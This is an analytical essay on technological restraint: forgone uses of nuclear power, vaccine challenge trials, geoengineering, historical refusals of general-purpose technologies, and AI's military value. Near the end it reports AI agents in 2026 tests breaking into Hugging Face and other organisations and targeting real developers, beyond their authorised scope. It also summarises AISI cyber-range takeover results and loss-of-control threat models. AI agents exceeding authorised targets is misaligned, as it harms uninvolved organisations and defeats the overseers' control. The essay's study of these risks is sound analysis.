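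Heninger (AI Impacts, 2023) estimates that challenge trials could have made covid vaccines available two months sooner. Multiplying those two months by the pandemic's monthly losses gives savings of $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 lives in the United States alone. A second method, which compares monthly deaths before and after vaccines arrived, gives only 20,000 lives. Heninger also considered a saving of six months, which would have required doctors to ignore medical ethics and expose volunteers directly to sick people, but he called that estimate very speculative.

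Even the two months are doubtful, because researchers would have had to finish all their preparations by July 2020. Heninger also reports that preparing a challenge trial usually takes at least 12 to 18 months and never less than eight. If work had begun in January 2020, eight months of preparation and a two-month trial would have ended in November, when Pfizer and Moderna announced the results of their ordinary trials.

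*Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck 2022) gives a history that fits this calculation. The American government spent more than $18 billion on testing and manufacturing vaccines, which removed many of the delays that challenge trials would have avoided. The virus was also spreading so widely that ordinary trials produced results quickly. Pfizer and Moderna told Congress in July 2020 that they had no plans for challenge trials. Johnson & Johnson, which was on a later schedule, paid for a strain of the virus in case infections became too rare to test its vaccine, but never needed it. British researchers infected their first volunteers in March 2021, after regulators had authorised several vaccines.

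On this account, the companies turned down challenge trials mainly because they had something better. Even so, others think the world lost time. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study estimating that the trials could have saved one to eight months.

### How much could one actor have kept?

Korzekwa is mainly unsure who would have gained. The value at stake in these cases ran to hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, but he couldn't tell whether any one decision-maker stood to gain closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. The table compares Heninger's estimates of the gain to everyone with what the best-placed actor might have kept. The division of the nuclear gain is inferred from how electricity markets work.

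| Technology | Gain to everyone | Gain to the best-placed actor |
|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | About $10 billion a year, for a large country |
| Nuclear power replacing a fifth of US electricity | $16 billion a year in cheaper electricity, $30 billion in climate damage avoided, 20,000 lives | Part of the $16 billion, shared by power companies and their customers |
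| Challenge trials for covid vaccines | $0.8–1.8 trillion in the US, if they saved two months | Billions in extra profit for Pfizer or Moderna, which Korzekwa doubts |

A country that cooled the planet on its own would get 0.1–1% of the benefit, and its neighbours might blame it for droughts. Smaller actors have even less reason to try. A coastal city can build dikes for the same money or less. A large oil company makes $10–25 billion a year and might want to protect its market, but it would risk a backlash in the countries where it sells oil. AI Impacts finds the net gain to such a company marginal and isn't surprised that other considerations prevailed.

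People who breathe cleaner air because of nuclear power don't pay the power company for it. Merrifield (2020), a former nuclear regulator, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that many owners were closing working reactors because cheap gas and subsidised renewables had undercut them, and that this would raise emissions. Those owners gave up a good deal of social value but hardly any profit. The German closures are a better example of restraint, because the plants were already built and cheap to run.

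In the vaccine case, Heninger and Korzekwa disagree about whether launching two months earlier would have earned Pfizer or Moderna much more money. Rosenheck adds that a death in a company's trial would have damaged the company's reputation, and perhaps public trust in vaccines.

Korzekwa also argued against dismissing these cases, because governments act on benefits that no company can collect, such as when they subsidise solar panels and pay for research on obesity. Counting their citizens' health and electricity bills, the Italian and German governments had a lot to lose by rejecting nuclear power, and they rejected it anyway. This was real restraint by governments, which could also impose restraint on an industry. But Germany lost a few billion dollars a year in an economy of about $4 trillion, and it had other sources of electricity.

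The three cases are good evidence that a technology can be very valuable to the world and still go unused, but poor evidence that a company will give up large profits, because none of the companies involved clearly stood to make such profits.

### Cloning and heritable genome editing

Human reproductive cloning, which means producing a child with the same genes as an existing person, is a common example of successful restraint. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, counts it among the precedents for not building human-level AI. Scientists first cloned an adult mammal in 1996, producing Dolly the sheep, and nobody has credibly shown a cloned human since.

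Human cloning is weaker evidence about valuable technologies than its fame suggests, because the gain from it is small. Dolly the sheep was the only success from 277 reconstructed eggs, and most couples who cannot conceive would rather use fertility treatment or a donor than risk so many failed pregnancies. In March 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration that called on states to prohibit human cloning. The vote was split, with 84 in favour, 34 against and 37 abstentions, partly because countries such as Britain wanted to keep cloning embryos for research. National laws and the risk to a doctor's career do more than the declaration to prevent human cloning.

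Heritable genome editing changes the genes of an embryo so that its descendants inherit the change. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Editing currently offers little for most inherited diseases, because parents can already have embryos screened and choose a healthy one. It would be worth far more if it could safely lower the risk of common diseases or make children taller or more intelligent, and parents would pay for that directly.

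AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists human genetic engineering as a plausible case, though the group has not investigated it. In 2025, however, an American company called Preventive announced about $30 million from investors for research on embryo editing, while several scientific societies asked for a ten-year moratorium on its use.

### What happened as the value rose?

If these technologies were held back because companies could capture little value from them, restraint should weaken when somebody finds a way to profit from them. Nuclear power is an early test of this. American electricity demand grew by 0.5 percent a year in the 2010s and by 0.9 percent a year from 2020 to 2024, and technology companies want far more power for AI. Pendleton, Levite and Dalton, in *New Nuclear Responsibility*, attribute much of the recent interest in reactors to those companies.

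The clearest example is the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner closed in 2019 because it was losing money. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy its output for twenty years, and the owner began work to restart it. Its benefit to air quality was worth as much in 2019, but nobody was paying for it.

Governments have loosened their rules too. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its radiation standards. Guerra and Khlaaf criticise such efforts for lowering long-established safety thresholds to get reactors built faster. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry* says the revival serves AI's demand for power "almost exclusively". Belgium repealed its phase-out law in May 2025, and Italy's government approved a draft law that year to allow nuclear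 power again, despite the two referendums. Taiwan, however, shut its last reactor in May 2025.

Permission to build nuclear reactors has returned faster than the ability to build them. The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, opened in 2023 and 2024, seven years late and more than $16 billion over their estimate. According to the Cato Institute, supporters of the previous nuclear revival had promised reactors in 48 months for $1,500–2,000 a kilowatt. Rhodium Group is more hopeful because the second Vogtle unit took half as long to build as the first, and suggests this may be the best time for American nuclear power in decades. China never stopped building reactors, and Pielke notes that its nuclear output has grown by almost 800 percent in twenty years, from a very low base.

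Restraint on geoengineering has weakened in some places and hardened in others. In May 2025 a British government research agency, ARIA, announced about £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including small outdoor experiments of the kind that campaigners had stopped before. In October a private company, Stardust, raised $60 million to develop its own reflective particles to sell to governments. Investors are betting that a government will one day pay for cooling, which would let a company profit from a benefit that had been too widely spread for anyone to sell. Florida made it a crime in June 2025 to release substances into the air to change the weather or the climate, following a similar ban in Tennessee.

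## Has any society ever given up a general-purpose technology?

Reactors, vaccine trials and geoengineering each serve one purpose, and a country that rejected one usually had another way to achieve that purpose. Most economists who write about AI compare it to electricity or the computer, which nearly every industry uses, often in ways their inventors did not foresee. They call these general-purpose technologies, or GPTs (unrelated to the GPT in ChatGPT). A society that had given up a general-purpose technology would be the closest precedent for giving up AI.

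### What makes a technology general-purpose

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the idea in the 1990s. In their account, a general-purpose technology has uses across much of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts complementary inventions in the industries that adopt it. These complementary inventions explain why it becomes so valuable. Let *z* be the quality of the shared technology, *T*ᵢ the know-how that industry *i* has built around it, and *V*ᵢ what the industry gains from the two together. The key assumption is that improving either one raises the return on improving the other:

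∂²*V*ᵢ / ∂*z* ∂*T*ᵢ > 0

Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, describe how electric motors changed factories. Steam-powered factories drove all their machines from a central shaft, and the machines that used the most power had to stand closest to it. Once each machine had its own electric motor, owners could arrange machines in the order of the production steps. This layout and better cutting tools prepared the way for Ford's assembly line. Factories with the new layout needed more motors, which made better motors worth inventing.

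The maker of a motor earns nothing from the assembly line that uses it. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that markets will tend to invest too little in general-purpose technologies because so much of the social value goes to people other than the maker. But spreading the gains also makes these technologies hard to give up. A ban on a product with one use has to overcome opposition from one industry, whereas a ban on electricity would take something from every industry, and each would have its own gain, *V*ᵢ, to defend.

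Bekar and his coauthors also require that the technology has no close substitute. This rules out the felt-tip pen, which a critic had offered as an example of an unimportant general-purpose invention. They don't require a visible effect on national productivity. Early theories predicted that productivity would slump while firms reorganised and then surge. Lasers spread from hospitals to shop checkouts without causing either, but Bekar and his coauthors still count them as a general-purpose technology.

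In their 2005 book *Economic Transformations*, the same three economists listed 24 general-purpose technologies:

- domesticated plants, domesticated animals, the smelting of ore, the wheel, writing, bronze and iron;
- the water wheel, the three-masted sailing ship and printing;
- the steam engine, the factory system, railways, iron steamships, the internal combustion engine and electricity;
- cars, aeroplanes, mass production, computers, lean production, the Internet, biotechnology and nanotechnology.

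Not everyone agrees with this list. In a review of the book, the economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006) asked why it included the wheel but not the screw or the ball-bearing, and whether "factory production" is a technique at all. Some scholars accept only two or three general-purpose technologies since the Industrial Revolution.

### Does AI qualify?

*AI and the Economy* (2026) treats the matter as settled and states that AI meets all three conditions. A 2025 paper from the OECD, *Is generative AI a general purpose technology*, is more careful and finds "considerable potential to qualify" on early evidence. (Generative AI is the kind that produces text, images or code.)

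Baily, Byrne and colleagues checked generative AI against each condition in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026). Continuing improvement is the easiest to show. The cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024, and the price of a unit of computing on a graphics chip fell to about one-sixtieth of its 2007 level by 2024. As examples of complementary inventions, they cite coding assistants, software that connects models to robots, and agents that handle medical paperwork.

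Wide use is less certain. A US Census Bureau survey found about 17 percent of firms using AI in March 2026, while the consultancy McKinsey reported 88 percent in November 2025. Most of the gap is probably due to firm size, because McKinsey's sample contains many large corporations and the Census sample contains few. Half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13 percent used it daily.

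Baily and colleagues call the evidence "suggestive". They doubt that most firms will reorganise quickly, and note that the productivity surge from computing came some fifty years after the transistor. Generative AI may also only replace the fading contribution of earlier machine learning. In *Generative AI* (2026), they also argue that the technology is an invention in the method of invention, meaning that it makes research cheaper. If so, anyone who gave it up would also lose later inventions that nobody can yet identify or value.

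Bresnahan himself was more cautious. In *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (2024), he observed that the early commercial uses of AI were narrow but extremely profitable, and that use across many industries would need further innovations. Agents may be one of these. AI looks like it is becoming a general-purpose technology, but the category has no sharp boundary. Bekar and his coauthors say that the computer was clearly not one in 1950 and clearly was one in 1990, and that people can argue about when it changed.

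### The usual candidates

#### Guns and ships in Japan

Tokugawa Japan is the most popular example, largely because of Noel Perrin's 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*, which describes a warrior class returning to the sword. Guns are not on the list of 24 general-purpose technologies, since most of an economy has no use for them. Historians also doubt that Japan gave them up, though it did neglect to improve them. The shogunate licensed and registered guns but never banned them, feudal lords kept them in their armouries, and schools went on teaching samurai to shoot. David Howell and other historians have described how farmers kept large numbers of guns to drive boar and deer from their fields.

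Japan came closer to giving up a general-purpose technology when it restricted shipping. In 1635 the shogunate forbade Japanese people to travel abroad and restricted the building of large ships. Oceangoing ships are on the list of general-purpose technologies, and the travel ban lasted more than two centuries. But coastal trade flourished under these rules, and Dutch and Chinese merchants continued to call at Nagasaki. The government lifted its restriction on large ships in 1853, within months of the arrival of the American warships.

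#### Ocean shipping in China

Between 1405 and 1433, Ming China sent large fleets across the Indian Ocean, some as far as East Africa. The court then stopped the voyages, which were expensive and brought in little revenue at a time when it also had to pay for defence against the Mongols. It kept an older ban on private overseas trade, and in the 1520s it ordered coastal officials to destroy large seagoing ships.

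China, then the richest state in the world, deliberately gave up long sea voyages for a time, and this probably cost it a great deal. But smugglers traded throughout, and pirates grew so strong that in 1567 the court let merchants sail legally from a port in Fujian. China also kept using ships on rivers, canals and much of the coast. Meanwhile, Europeans went on improving the ships they used for long voyages.

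#### Printing in the Ottoman Empire

*The Coming Wave*, a 2023 book by Mustafa Suleyman, who cofounded the AI company DeepMind, uses the Ottoman Empire as an example. A review from Air University describes the example as a thwarted attempt to restrict the printing press. Sultans supposedly banned printing in the 1480s and again in 1515, but historians have not found the text of either decree, and the reports come from later writers.

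Even without a ban, Ottoman Muslims took up printing, a very useful technology, more than two centuries after Jews in the same empire did. Jewish printers were working in Istanbul by 1493, and Armenian and Greek printers followed. In 1588 the sultan protected merchants who imported printed books in Arabic. But Muslims had no press of their own for Turkish books until the 1720s, and it issued only 17 titles before it closed in the 1740s. Scribes stood to lose work, type for the joined-up Arabic script was expensive, and many readers preferred manuscripts.

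#### A computer network in the Soviet Union

In 1962 the Soviet computer scientist Viktor Glushkov began planning OGAS, a national network that would carry economic data between factories and planners. The Politburo declined to fund the full version in 1970, after the finance ministry and the statistical agency had fought over who would control it. Nobody involved seems to have thought networks were too dangerous to build. The Soviet Union rejected only this design for an economic network, at a time when the Internet did not yet exist. It went on making computers, many of them copied from IBM's, and its armed forces had their own networks.

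#### The wheel in the Middle East

The least famous case, in the Middle East, is the closest to a real loss. According to *Technically Lost*, an essay on forgotten inventions, the region lost the wheel and the oxcart between the 5th and 19th centuries. It also had a block-printing industry from the 9th century to the 14th, which was forgotten so completely that scholars rediscovered it only recently.

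The usual explanation for why wheeled transport disappeared is the camel. A pack camel needed no road and cost less to run than a cart, so carters went out of business. People kept the wheel for pottery and for lifting water. A whole region moved its goods without the wheel for more than a thousand years, which weakens the idea that nobody can do without a general-purpose technology. But nobody decided to hold back. Camels were a close substitute for the wheel, at least for transport, and steamships replaced the three-masted ship in a similar way.

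### What is "none in 24" worth?

None of these cases is a deliberate decision by humankind to forgo a technology on the list. A forecaster could turn this into a probability with Laplace's rule of succession. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, the rule puts the chance that it will happen on the next trial at

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

With *s* = 0 and *n* = 24 this gives 1/26, or about 4 percent. To see how high the true rate could plausibly be, find the value of *p* at which 24 misses in a row would have only a 5 percent chance:

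(1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

So the upper 95 percent bound is about 12 percent, which is low but not low enough to call giving up a general-purpose technology impossible. The bound also assumes that the 24 cases are independent.

The 24 general-purpose technologies aren't independent of one another. Electricity made the computer possible, and the computer made the Internet possible. Railways and steamships used the steam engine, and cars and aeroplanes used the internal combustion engine. A society that had accepted the internal combustion engine had little reason to refuse the car. One reasonable grouping puts the 24 into 11 families, and the narrowest definitions leave about three technologies.

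| What counts as a trial | Number of trials | Laplace estimate | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every technology on the list | 24 | 4% | 12% |
| Each family of related technologies | 11 | 8% | 24% |
| Only the major ones since the Industrial Revolution | 3 | 20% | 63% |
| Only serious attempts by humankind to forgo one | 0 | 50% | 100% |

The last row contains no information, since 50 percent is what Laplace's rule assumes before any trial has taken place. Yet it may be the row that best fits the question, because people rarely tried to forgo the technologies on the list, and a lack of attempts doesn't show how hard it would be to succeed. They rarely tried because they didn't think of these technologies as a threat to everyone. Weavers feared for their wages and rulers feared revolt or foreign influence, but those who built the early steam engines did not know what burning coal would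 do to the climate.

The list also has a selection effect, which partly explains why it includes no technology that was given up. A technology must be widely used to be listed, so one that people stopped early could not qualify, however useful it might have become. The economist Vernon Ruttan counted nuclear energy among the general-purpose technologies, but it is not on the list of 24. It might have been if regulators and voters had been more favorable to it.

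### Keeping the technology and banning a use

When people have feared a broadly useful technology, they have usually kept it and forbidden particular uses or forms of it. Nuclear physics is the best-known case. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most of its members from having nuclear weapons, also affirms their right to civil nuclear energy. Inspectors check that nobody diverts civil material to weapons.

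Nuclear inspectors can measure how enriched uranium is. Natural uranium is 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3–5 percent, and bombs usually use about 90 percent. About thirty countries run power reactors, and nine have nuclear weapons. Hospitals use radioactive tracers in tens of millions of scans a year.

Civil and military uses of nuclear technology cannot be fully separated, however. The same centrifuges can make fuel for a reactor or a bomb, and a plant that has enriched uranium for a reactor has already done more than half the work of enriching it for a weapon. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Supplier countries then tightened their export rules, so enforcing the ban on weapons also made civil nuclear technology harder for some states to buy.

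Biotechnology is on the list of 24, and it is the list's clearest case of a technology whose developers feared from the start that it might harm outsiders. Bekar and his coauthors trace it to the discovery of enzymes that cut DNA at a chosen point, followed by ways of sorting the fragments and joining them. Joining DNA fragments worried the biologists who asked for the 1974 moratorium, which lasted less than a year.

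American guidelines of 1976 prohibited the riskiest genetic engineering experiments and required stricter laboratories for more hazardous ones. The authorities relaxed these rules as experience accumulated, and by 1982 American patients could buy insulin made by engineered bacteria. Governments still restrict particular uses. A 1972 convention bans germ weapons. European farmers grow almost no genetically modified crops, though they feed their animals imported ones. Many countries forbid editing embryos that will become children, but in 2023 British and American regulators approved a treatment for sickle cell disease that edits a patient's own blood cells.

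These restrictions left most of the technologies' commercial value intact, which is probably a large part of why they lasted. They also depended on people being able to describe the forbidden use and, in the nuclear case, detect it. But a state could still hide a banned use within permitted research, as the Soviet Union did with its germ weapons programme.

### Impossible, or never tried?

Suleyman's history supports the pessimistic reading. He thinks AI and synthetic biology are hard to contain because they are general, evolve very quickly, have asymmetric effects and are increasingly autonomous (NDU Press, 2025). According to a paraphrase by the P2P Foundation, none of the attempts to contain the printing press, the crossbow or the flying shuttle "worked in the long run", and neither did the resistance of Japan and China to foreign technology. Suleyman still wants governments to try containment,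 but the Air University reviewer thinks this history undermines his appeal.

"In the long run" is a demanding standard. Japan kept its people from sailing abroad for more than 200 years, and anyone who managed to pause AI for ten years would call that a success. The wave metaphor in Suleyman's title may also make the outcome seem more certain than it was. In another review, Mitcham and Fuchs write that historians of technology would call the metaphor simplistic. A wave arrives whatever people do, but what happened in the Ottoman and Soviet cases depended on who controlled a budget or a trade.

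Those who think the record shows only that no society tried to give up a general-purpose technology have the better case about the numbers, but they need to explain why none tried. One reason is that these technologies benefit many people who would resist losing them, which is also true of AI. The other is that few people saw a common danger. This is less true of AI, since the heads of several leading companies have said it could endanger everyone and have asked for a slower pace.

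The local cases are more informative than the absence of a global one. Rulers in Japan and China held back useful technologies for generations, against the interests of their own merchants, so restraint was possible despite domestic demand. It left them vulnerable because other countries kept improving those technologies. A state that gave up AI on its own would be vulnerable in the same way, and would probably feel the effects much sooner. No recorded case shows what would happen if its rivals held back too.

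## Is AI more decisive in war than the weapons that were banned?

A state that gave up AI while its rivals kept it would be weaker in war, but how much weaker depends on what AI can do for its armed forces. People who call AI decisive may mean any of these things:

- AI makes armed forces better at many separate tasks.
- AI gives a large edge in one field, above all in cyber operations.
- Very advanced AI would give its owner lasting dominance over every other state.

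AI would stand apart from every weapon in the historical record only if it gave lasting dominance, since even the atomic bomb gave the United States a monopoly for just four years. The claim that it will do so also has the least evidence of any claim about AI in war, because nobody has yet built the systems that would provide such dominance.

### Better at many tasks

Most research on military innovation is about particular weapons, such as aircraft carriers. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) instead studied how a general-purpose technology, electricity, affected armed forces. They found that it helped in many areas at once, that much of the benefit came indirectly through more productive factories, and that these effects took decades. For example, Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, the British fleet had wireless sets by 1900, and Germany equipped its whole air force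 with radio in 1938. The US Navy needed about fifteen years to absorb radio, partly because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board.

Industry mattered as much as time. In 1914 the Russian army lost the Battle of Tannenberg, where the Germans captured 100,000 men, largely because it had few means of communication. Yet Russia's submarines were nearly as good as Britain's. Ding and Dafoe explain that a small group of specialists can run good submarines, but electrifying a whole military takes electrical companies and engineers, which Russia lacked.

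If AI follows electricity's timetable, its largest military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s. Electricity is a single case, and Ding and Dafoe mention evidence that newer technologies raise productivity sooner. But they still seem right to warn against confusing fast progress in a technology with fast adoption by armies. If adoption is the slow step, armies would lose little in the first years of a pause in training new models, because they would still be learning to use the existing ones.

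People tend to expect more from new weapons than the weapons deliver. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes the US Navy's rail gun. Officials called it revolutionary, but the navy cancelled it in 2021 after spending fifteen years and about $500 million on it. The article attributes such optimism partly to programme managers, who have to defend their budgets, and partly to people's habit of accepting weak evidence for what they want to believe. It also endorses Amara's law, that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run.

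Military AI has a mixed record so far. It helps American satellites detect missile launches earlier and predicts faults in more than 3,000 aircraft. But an experimental program for recognising missiles was right only about 25 percent of the time when the missiles were viewed from a new angle, and it reported 90 percent confidence in its wrong answers. A squad of marines got past another detection system by hiding under cardboard boxes and turning somersaults.

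These gains resemble those from radio, which no army has given up. Trabucco observes that efforts to ban a technology usually fail once it is central to military power. A ban on all military AI would also be hard to define, because there is no single product to forbid.

### Cyber operations

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks and measures how far a model gets when told to take one over. Taking over one of these networks, called The Last Ones, requires 32 steps and would take people an estimated 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's model was the first to complete the takeover, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

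These figures were out of date within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model doubled the number of completions and solved a second network, Cooling Tower. AISI then built harder networks, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy.

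| Simulated network | Results reported | Model | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
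| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | Every completed run |

The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, a government could attempt thousands of attacks at once.

The tests leave out much of what an attacker would face. The first two networks had no active defenders, and nobody was watching Zero Energy for intruders either. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a mistake in the network's setup gave them an easier start than it intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told organisations not to read the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*,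 by the security company Irregular, concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The model was also hardly better than its predecessor at evading detection.

So AI probably gives a real edge against ordinary networks, though nobody has tested how much that would help in a war. The edge may also be brief. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by about seven months on AISI's simulated networks, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI cautions that this gap does not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps as quickly. Defenders can use the same models. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff had frontier models search a test copy of their research platform, and they found and fixed a flaw that would have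 let intruders impersonate other users.

Germany's lead in chlorine gas in 1915 also lasted only months. But AI companies keep releasing better models, so a state that stays ahead renews its lead each time it runs out. If it stopped, it would lose that lead within a year or so, which makes even a short pause look risky to a cyber command.

### Lasting dominance

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the best-known strategic case for taking lasting dominance seriously. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They consider what could happen if AI could do AI research without people. A company could run 10,000 copies, each working perhaps 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Even if research went only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would fit into a year. The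 result could be superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

A superintelligence could speed up every kind of weapons research. It might find a way to track nuclear submarines or shoot down an enemy's remaining missiles, leaving the enemy unable to retaliate. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this outcome a "strategic monopoly", in which every rival's fate depends on one state's will.

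The article on optimism describes the "fallacy of the last move", the belief that one new weapon will settle a competition for good. It does not discuss their paper, but this error would undermine it. In the early 1970s the United States put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, and its officials assumed that nobody would match American miniaturisation for a generation. The Soviet Union soon did, and because its missiles could lift more, it fitted more warheads on each. Both countries were then less safe, because whichever fired first could destroy the other's land-based missiles with a fraction of its own.

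Numbers can also beat quality. Burdette and colleagues (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a report for the RAND Corporation, recommend that the US military use AI in ways that exploit mass. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* describes one of their examples, in which 300 superb autonomous fighters meet 950 cheap drones. The figures fit Lanchester's square law, a model from the First World War, in which a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its size. Suppose each fighter is nine times as effective as a drone:

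fighters: 9 × 300² = 810,000

drones: 1 × 950² = 902,500

The drones win with about 300 left, since √(902,500 − 810,000) ≈ 304. The law assumes that every aircraft can fire at every enemy, which is only approximately true in real air battles. But it shows why a state with better AI could still lose to one with more factories.

People who expect lasting dominance can reply that none of this helps a rival who has no time to respond. Their argument depends on the leader turning its advantage into working weapons before others catch up. If leads in AI last months and weapons take years to build, a monopoly would require AI to speed up factories and testing as much as it speeds up research. That could happen, but so far there is much more evidence that AI speeds up writing software.

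Hendrycks and his coauthors do not want any state to try for a monopoly. They expect rivals to sabotage the attempt, first by spying and hacking and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and they think the threat alone may postpone superintelligence. On this view, AI's value leads to restraint. The more a state could gain from superintelligence, the more its rivals would do to stop it, so *g* and *p* rise together in the rule for holding back.

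*Against racing to AGI* (2025) also prefers deterrence to a race, but expects deterrence to slow progress rather than end it. The paper warns of military escalation. If companies learned to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable.

### What governments believe

Governments act on what they think a weapon is worth. Germany used chlorine in 1915, before anyone knew how little gas would achieve. A government that believes AI can give it lasting dominance will likewise refuse a pause, even if such dominance is impossible.

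American officials have made large claims about AI's importance. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said that AI could "alter the balance of power in the world". General James Rainey, of the US Army Futures Command, said the present change was as significant as the nuclear arms race, and potentially as significant as the Industrial Revolution. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what its makers intend.

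President Xi has sounded more balanced, telling the Politburo in April 2025 that AI is a strategic technology that brings unprecedented opportunities and risks. He also called for China to become self-reliant in AI. The Chinese armed forces have long planned for "intelligentised" warfare.

*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* treats the American statements more as signs of priorities than as tested judgements, and says it is hard to tell sober analysis from bureaucratic positioning. The distinction may not matter much for restraint. When Trump says that whoever wins AI wins, Beijing has to prepare for an opponent who believes it, and its preparations then seem to prove him right. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a voluntary halt is implausible because "militaries desire precisely these hazardous capabilities" and because neither side could check that the other had stopped.

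Even so, the United States and China have begun to talk about AI. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day, and that same day Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". The agreement sets no limits on AI, but it deals with accidents, which neither side wants. The closest the two countries have come to a limit was in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That was easy to promise because neither leader had much to gain from giving AI that decision.

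### A weapon its owner cannot control

The argument so far depends on AI doing what its owner wants. An AI agent that attacks the wrong target could drag its owner into a war, much as germ weapons can drift back onto the troops who release them. A weapon that can harm its owner in this way may have little military value, even if it is extremely powerful.

In 2026 AI companies lost control of their own agents several times. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 model also targeted real software developers during a test by AISI, a government tester, according to iTnews'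 *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI found no resulting harm and has searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour.

In these tests, the people who knew the models best could not keep them to their chosen targets, which is the least an army would require of a weapon. The companies and AISI were measuring the models' ability to attack, so the incidents don't show that an ordinary AI product will start hacking. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, and in September it reportedly shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. By December, however, AISI was reporting on GPT-6.2 Astra, so the failures had delayed OpenAI by only weeks or months.

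How much risk a state will accept depends on its rivals. Suppose it gains *V* if it builds a powerful system and keeps control, and loses *L* if it loses control, which happens with probability *q*. If it holds back, a rival may build the system first, and that costs it *D*. Building looks better when

(1 − *q*)*V* − *qL* > −*D*

which is the same as

*q* < (*V* + *D*) / (*V* + *L*)

Let *V* be 1 and *L* be 9. If rivals are also holding back, *D* is 0, and the state should not build once the risk of losing control reaches 10 percent. If *D*, the harm from losing the race, is 4, the state will accept any risk below 50 percent. If it thinks losing the race is as bad as losing control, *D* equals *L*, and it will build however large the risk.

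Hendrycks and his coauthors fear this last case, and recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They contrast it with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. Hendrycks and his coauthors also think that a state that let AI improve itself at full speed would probably lose control of it. Leaders who agreed would hold back in the first two cases above, but not in the last.

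The algebra also shows why two states might want to stop together. An escaped system would not stay in the country that built it, so each state's project endangers both. If each could verify that the other had stopped, *D* would fall towards zero and a fairly small risk would deter both.

Countries have made such an agreement before about nuclear weapons, the most decisive weapons of all. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave themselves almost undefended against each other's missiles. A working defence would have been very valuable to either country, but each feared that the other's defence would make a first strike tempting. Hendrycks and his coauthors want states to reach a similar understanding not to fortify their AI data centres against attack.

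This precedent is weaker than it looks, because missile defence did not work very well. In 1966 the American army secretary said that all the major engineering problems were solved. But the one American site opened in 1975 and closed within months, because it cost too much and officials doubted that it could stop a large attack. The two superpowers gave up a technology that was of doubtful use at the time, though they might have wanted it badly later.

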